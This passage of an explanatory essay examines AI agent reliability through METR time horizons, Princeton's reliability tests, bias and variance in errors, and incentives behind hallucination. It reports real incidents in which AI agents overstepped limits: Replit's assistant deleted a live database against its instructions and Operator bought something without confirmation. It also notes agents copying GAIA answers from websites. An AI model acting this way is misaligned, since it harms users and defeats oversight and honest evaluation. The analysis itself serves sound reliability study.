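Here $t$ is the length of the task, $h$ is the length at which the agent succeeds half the time, and $\beta$ sets how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. METR calls $h$ the 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is the length at which the curve gives an 80% success rate. Task length is measured by how long the task takes a human, and agents usually finish several times faster.

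On METR's original set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. Reducing its failure rate from one in two to one in five therefore means giving it tasks less than a tenth as long.

METR (2026) moved to a larger set of tasks in January, on which Opus 4.5's 50% horizon was 5 hours 20 minutes. In March it corrected a statistical mistake, which lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours, and an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which METR added in May, reached at least 16 hours. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, so we can't tell how far Mythos Preview exceeds that figure.

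METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), reports that both horizons had doubled about every seven months, mainly because models became more reliable and better at adapting to mistakes. At that pace, a model's successors would need about two years to raise the 80% horizon from 27 minutes to 4 hours 49 minutes, or less if progress has sped up since 2024, as the paper suggests it may have.

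### Why the 80% horizon is so short

The philosopher Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of human working time. Success then decays like a radioactive material, with the 50% horizon as the half-life. For Opus 4.5, whose half-life would be 289 minutes, the 80% horizon should be

$$289\times\log_2\frac{1}{0.8}\approx93\text{ minutes}$$

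METR's figure is 27 minutes, so Opus 4.5 does much worse on short tasks than Ord's model predicts. One possible reason is that agents are most likely to fail early in a task. Hamilton (2026) fitted METR's data with a curve that lets the failure rate change as a task goes on, and found that the rate falls. Ord now thinks his assumption of a constant rate was probably wrong.

Hamilton compares models' errors on long tasks to cancer in large animals. A whale has far more cells that could become cancerous than a mouse does, and it lives much longer, so large animals have probably evolved better ways to correct errors. He asks whether larger models also become better at suppressing errors. If they don't, he argues, scaling alone may not make agents reliable enough to work on their own.

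But the same curve can arise even if the failure rate stays constant during each task. Suppose an agent has a 0.1% chance of failing each minute on half of all tasks and a 2% chance on the other half. Most of its successes on long tasks come from the easier half, so its average failure rate appears to fall as tasks get longer. Its 80% horizon would be about 24 minutes and its 50% horizon about 112 minutes, nearly five times as long. If every task had the same constant failure rate, the 50% horizon would be 3.1 times as long as the 80% horizon.

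Zhao (2026) proves a general version of this point in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*. If an agent's 80% horizon is less than a quarter of its 50% horizon, the curve is compatible with a failure rate that falls, stays constant or rises during each task. Opus 4.5's 80% horizon is less than a tenth of its 50% horizon, so its curve is compatible with all three.

Repeated runs give more information, because if tasks differ greatly in difficulty, an agent will succeed every time on some and fail every time on others. METR found this pattern with GPT-5, which always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Zhao used METR's repeated runs to estimate how the failure rate changes during a task. For the five leading models on the original tasks, the estimates suggested that the rate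 rises. On the newer tasks, the result depended on how METR had obtained the human completion times.

Zhao's test also relies on assumptions that the data can't confirm, especially that a long task is like a short one that goes on for longer. So Hamilton's explanation remains possible, but the short 80% horizon isn't good evidence for it. If agents fail mostly at the start, splitting a job into short pieces could make failure more likely, because each piece has a new start. If instead certain tasks are too hard for an agent, users should find out which ones and keep them for people.

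Neither horizon shows whether an agent meets the 99.9% standard. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. Extrapolation can't replace that measurement, because the estimate depends too much on the curve chosen. For Opus 4.5, Ord's constant rate gives a 99% horizon of about 4 minutes, while a curve of METR's type through the model's two published horizons gives about 7 seconds.

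### Princeton's reliability tests

METR measures how often agents succeed, whereas Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton also measure how they fail. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two sets of tasks. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing and work with files. τ-bench simulates customer service at an airline, and the researchers used only 26 of its 50 tasks because the other 24 contained errors.

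Each agent did every task five times under the same conditions. The researchers also tried five rewordings of each task, changed the format of the data and introduced artificial technical faults. After each task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100. The overall reliability score averages consistency, robustness and predictability. Safety is scored separately because a rare disaster might barely change an average.

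Four of the 15 agents in Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* show how the scores can diverge:

| Agent | Accuracy | Reliability | Consistent outcomes | Calibration | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most accurate | 80.0% | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.54 |
| Most reliable | 74.6% | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.75 |
| Least consistent | 50.3% | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Least accurate | 16.7% | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.36 | 0.57 |

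An agent is well calibrated if it succeeds on about 80% of the tasks for which it reports 80% confidence. Discrimination is the probability that the agent reported more confidence on a task it solved than on one it failed, so 0.5 is chance level. The most accurate agent scored only 0.54 on discrimination. A company that used this agent's confidence ratings to decide which cases to send to staff would do little better than if it chose them at random.

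Rabanser and colleagues conclude that two years of progress improved accuracy greatly but reliability only slightly. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. Larger models were generally better calibrated and more robust, but smaller ones were often at least as consistent. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more between runs because they have more ways to solve a problem.

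The contrast between accuracy and reliability depends partly on how they are measured. The reliability score rises only from 0.69 for the least reliable agent to 0.87 for the most reliable, but that cuts the distance from a perfect score by 58%, from 0.31 to 0.13. The error rate of the same two agents falls by 70%, from 83.3% to 25.4%, so by this measure reliability isn't far behind accuracy. Robustness was already above 0.8 for every agent, so it had little room to raise the average. An agent that fails every time also counts as consistent, which is probably why the least accurate agent scores 0.80 on consistency.

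An early version of the paper made agents look less consistent than they were, because a mistake in the formula gave a score of zero to any task on which the five runs didn't all agree. Under the corrected formula, a task with four successes in five scores 0.36. The blog post, written before the correction, puts consistency at 30% to 75%. The corrected scores run from 55% to 87%, although newer models account for some of the difference. The tests also cover only two kinds of work, with one set of supporting software for each, and better software might make the same models more reliable.

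### Erratic mistakes

A model that always gives the same wrong answer needs a different remedy from one that gives a new wrong answer each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, separated these two kinds of error with a standard formula:

$$\text{error}=\text{bias}^2+\text{variance}$$

Bias is how far a model's average answer is from the correct one, and variance is how much its answers scatter around their average. The researchers call the share of error due to variance "error-incoherence". They collected at least 30 answers to each question from Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 models. The tests included questions about science and general knowledge, and repairs to real software.

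Errors became more incoherent as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Hard questions take longer, which could explain the pattern, so the researchers also compared short and long answers to the same question. The long answers were more incoherent but about as accurate. However, when developers' settings allowed models to reason for longer, incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. Unusually long answers may therefore be a sign of incoherence rather than its cause.

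Among the Qwen3 models in the study, which had up to 32 billion parameters, larger models made fewer errors on all groups of questions. Their remaining errors became less incoherent on easy questions and more incoherent on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small transformers to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a curve. As these networks grew, bias fell faster than variance. The researchers infer that scale alone is unlikely to eliminate erratic errors.

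Incoherence is the share of error that comes from variance, so it can rise even when a model's answers become more consistent. Suppose that a small model has a squared bias of 0.30 and a variance of 0.10, while a large one has 0.05 of each. Incoherence doubles from 25% to 50%, but variance halves. The result therefore doesn't mean that users will see larger models behave more erratically overall.

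Erratic errors are also easier to remove. With o4-mini, averaging several answers to a question divided the variance by the number of answers and left the bias unchanged. For the invented models, averaging ten answers would cut the total error from 0.10 to 0.055 for the large one, but only from 0.40 to 0.31 for the small one. Hägele and colleagues point out that this seldom works for agents that act in the world, since an agent can't send the same email ten times and average the results.

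### Confident falsehoods

Some errors are especially hard to notice because the model presents them as facts. In May 2025, researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, a model with about 600 billion parameters, for the birthday of one of them, Adam Kalai, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different wrong dates. They also asked three popular models for the title of Kalai's dissertation, and none gave the right title or year.

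Kalai and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, explain such answers in two stages, starting with pretraining. A birthday can't be inferred from other facts, so a model can only learn it from text that mentions it. If the text mentions it just once, the model has little basis for preferring the true date to another plausible one. Kalai and colleagues show that, under certain assumptions, a pretrained model's error rate on such facts should be at least about the share that appear exactly once in the training text. If a fifth of the birthdays in the text appear once, the model should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no errors.

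The second stage explains why later training doesn't remove the problem. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess at a birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point, while an honest admission earns nothing, so developers who want high scores have a reason to train models that guess. Kalai and colleagues propose deducting points for wrong answers. If a wrong answer costs three points, guessing pays only when the model is more than 75% sure. At 60% confidence, the expected score is

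$$0.6\times1-0.4\times3=-0.6$$

so it would do better to say "I don't know".

This argument doesn't depend on transformers or next-word prediction, and the researchers also apply it to reasoning models and models that search for information. Greater size may help a model remember rare facts, but it doesn't add facts to the training text or remove the reward for guessing. Under the theory, false statements still aren't inevitable, because a model can decline to answer.

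The first stage is a mathematical result about simplified models. The second is a plausible account of incentives, but it doesn't measure how much of the problem the scoring causes. Penalties also help only if a model can distinguish its good answers from its bad ones, which the most accurate agent in Princeton's tests could barely do.

Theoretical results about hallucination also depend on how the term is defined. *Innovation* (2026) examines an earlier framework by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, which defines a fact as a statement that the source of the training documents could contain. Under that definition, a model trained on Wikipedia "hallucinates" whenever it produces a statement that isn't in Wikipedia, even a true one. The 2025 paper avoids this problem by separating valid statements from errors directly.

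### Failures in everyday use

In 2025, an AI assistant from the programming-tools company Replit deleted a customer's live database, although its instructions forbade this. The assistant could write working software, but it violated a restriction that a new employee would have understood.

A booking agent at Uber failed in a simpler way. According to Arize's *Agent reliability*, a mother was ordering a ride to San Francisco airport by voice when her child said something about wanting pizza. The agent took this as an instruction and began changing the route to a restaurant. Tests before release had missed the problem, which was discovered because conversations that usually took four or five turns were taking 15 or 20. Arize sells software for monitoring agents, so it has an interest in such stories, and its account is the only one for this case. The mistake resembles the one with the five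 small kiwis, where a remark that a person would ignore changed the answer.

Not every harmful action is a sign of brittleness. Also in 2025, OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses websites, bought something without getting the user's required confirmation. Operator had the skill to make the purchase, but nobody had authorized it. The Princeton researchers saw a similar fault in their own tests. Some agents copied the answers to GAIA from websites that host them, so the researchers had to block those sites.

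A more capable agent should be less likely to confuse a child's remark with an instruction, but it could be more likely to find a forbidden shortcut, since finding one takes ability. Counting both as unreliability would make it hard to see whether brittleness is declining. The Replit case is harder to classify than the other two because the agent also broke a rule, but deleting the database did nothing to advance the customer's work.

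Rabanser and colleagues argue that tests like theirs could have revealed the weaknesses of Replit's assistant and Operator before release. This is plausible, but they inferred it by matching known failures to their measures afterwards, without testing either product.

### Checks, tools and retries

People already use unreliable models productively by adding safeguards. In the 100-step example, suppose that a checker catches 90% of the agent's mistakes and the agent redoes those steps correctly. The rate of uncorrected mistakes falls from 1% to about 0.1% per step, and the chance of finishing the job rises from 37% to 90%. Under the illustrative exponent of −0.3, achieving this through training would take around 2,000 times as much compute. The improvement depends on the checker catching mistakes that the agent misses, and a second copy of the same model may miss them too.

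Retries help when software can recognize a success, as with a program that has good tests, but they don't help with a task that the agent always fails. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeds half the time on the mixed third, one attempt succeeds on about 50% of all these tasks and five attempts on about 66%, and more attempts can't raise the rate above 67%.

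Tools and permissions can prevent certain errors. A calculator removes most arithmetic mistakes, and an agent without permission to delete a live database can't delete it, even if it misreads its instructions. A payment system can refuse to charge a card until the user confirms, which protects against both brittle agents and those that exceed their authority. These safeguards work best against failures that someone has foreseen.

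Human review is still the most common check on a model's output. Rabanser and colleagues distinguish tools whose output a person reviews before it takes effect from systems whose output is final. They think this is why coding assistants spread quickly despite their mistakes, and why an agent that fails unpredictably 10% of the time can be useful as an assistant but unacceptable as a replacement for a person. The benefit of an assistant depends on how long the review takes. If a person needs 30 minutes to do a task and 10 minutes to review the agent's result, and has to redo one result in ten, the average is 13 minutes per task. If the review takes 25 minutes, the average is 28, and the agent saves only 2 minutes.

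These methods are a good answer to critics who say that brittle models can't be useful. They are a weaker answer to Marcus, who recommends combining networks with explicit rules, because software tests and payment limits are explicit rules. They also don't support the claim that size cures brittleness, because the added reliability comes from outside the network. A better model can write more of its own tests, as GPT-5.6 Sol wrote its own chess engine, but it still needs some way to find out whether a result is right. Programmers can often check a result by computer in seconds, but a company that asks for advice on a merger may not know for years whether the advice was right.
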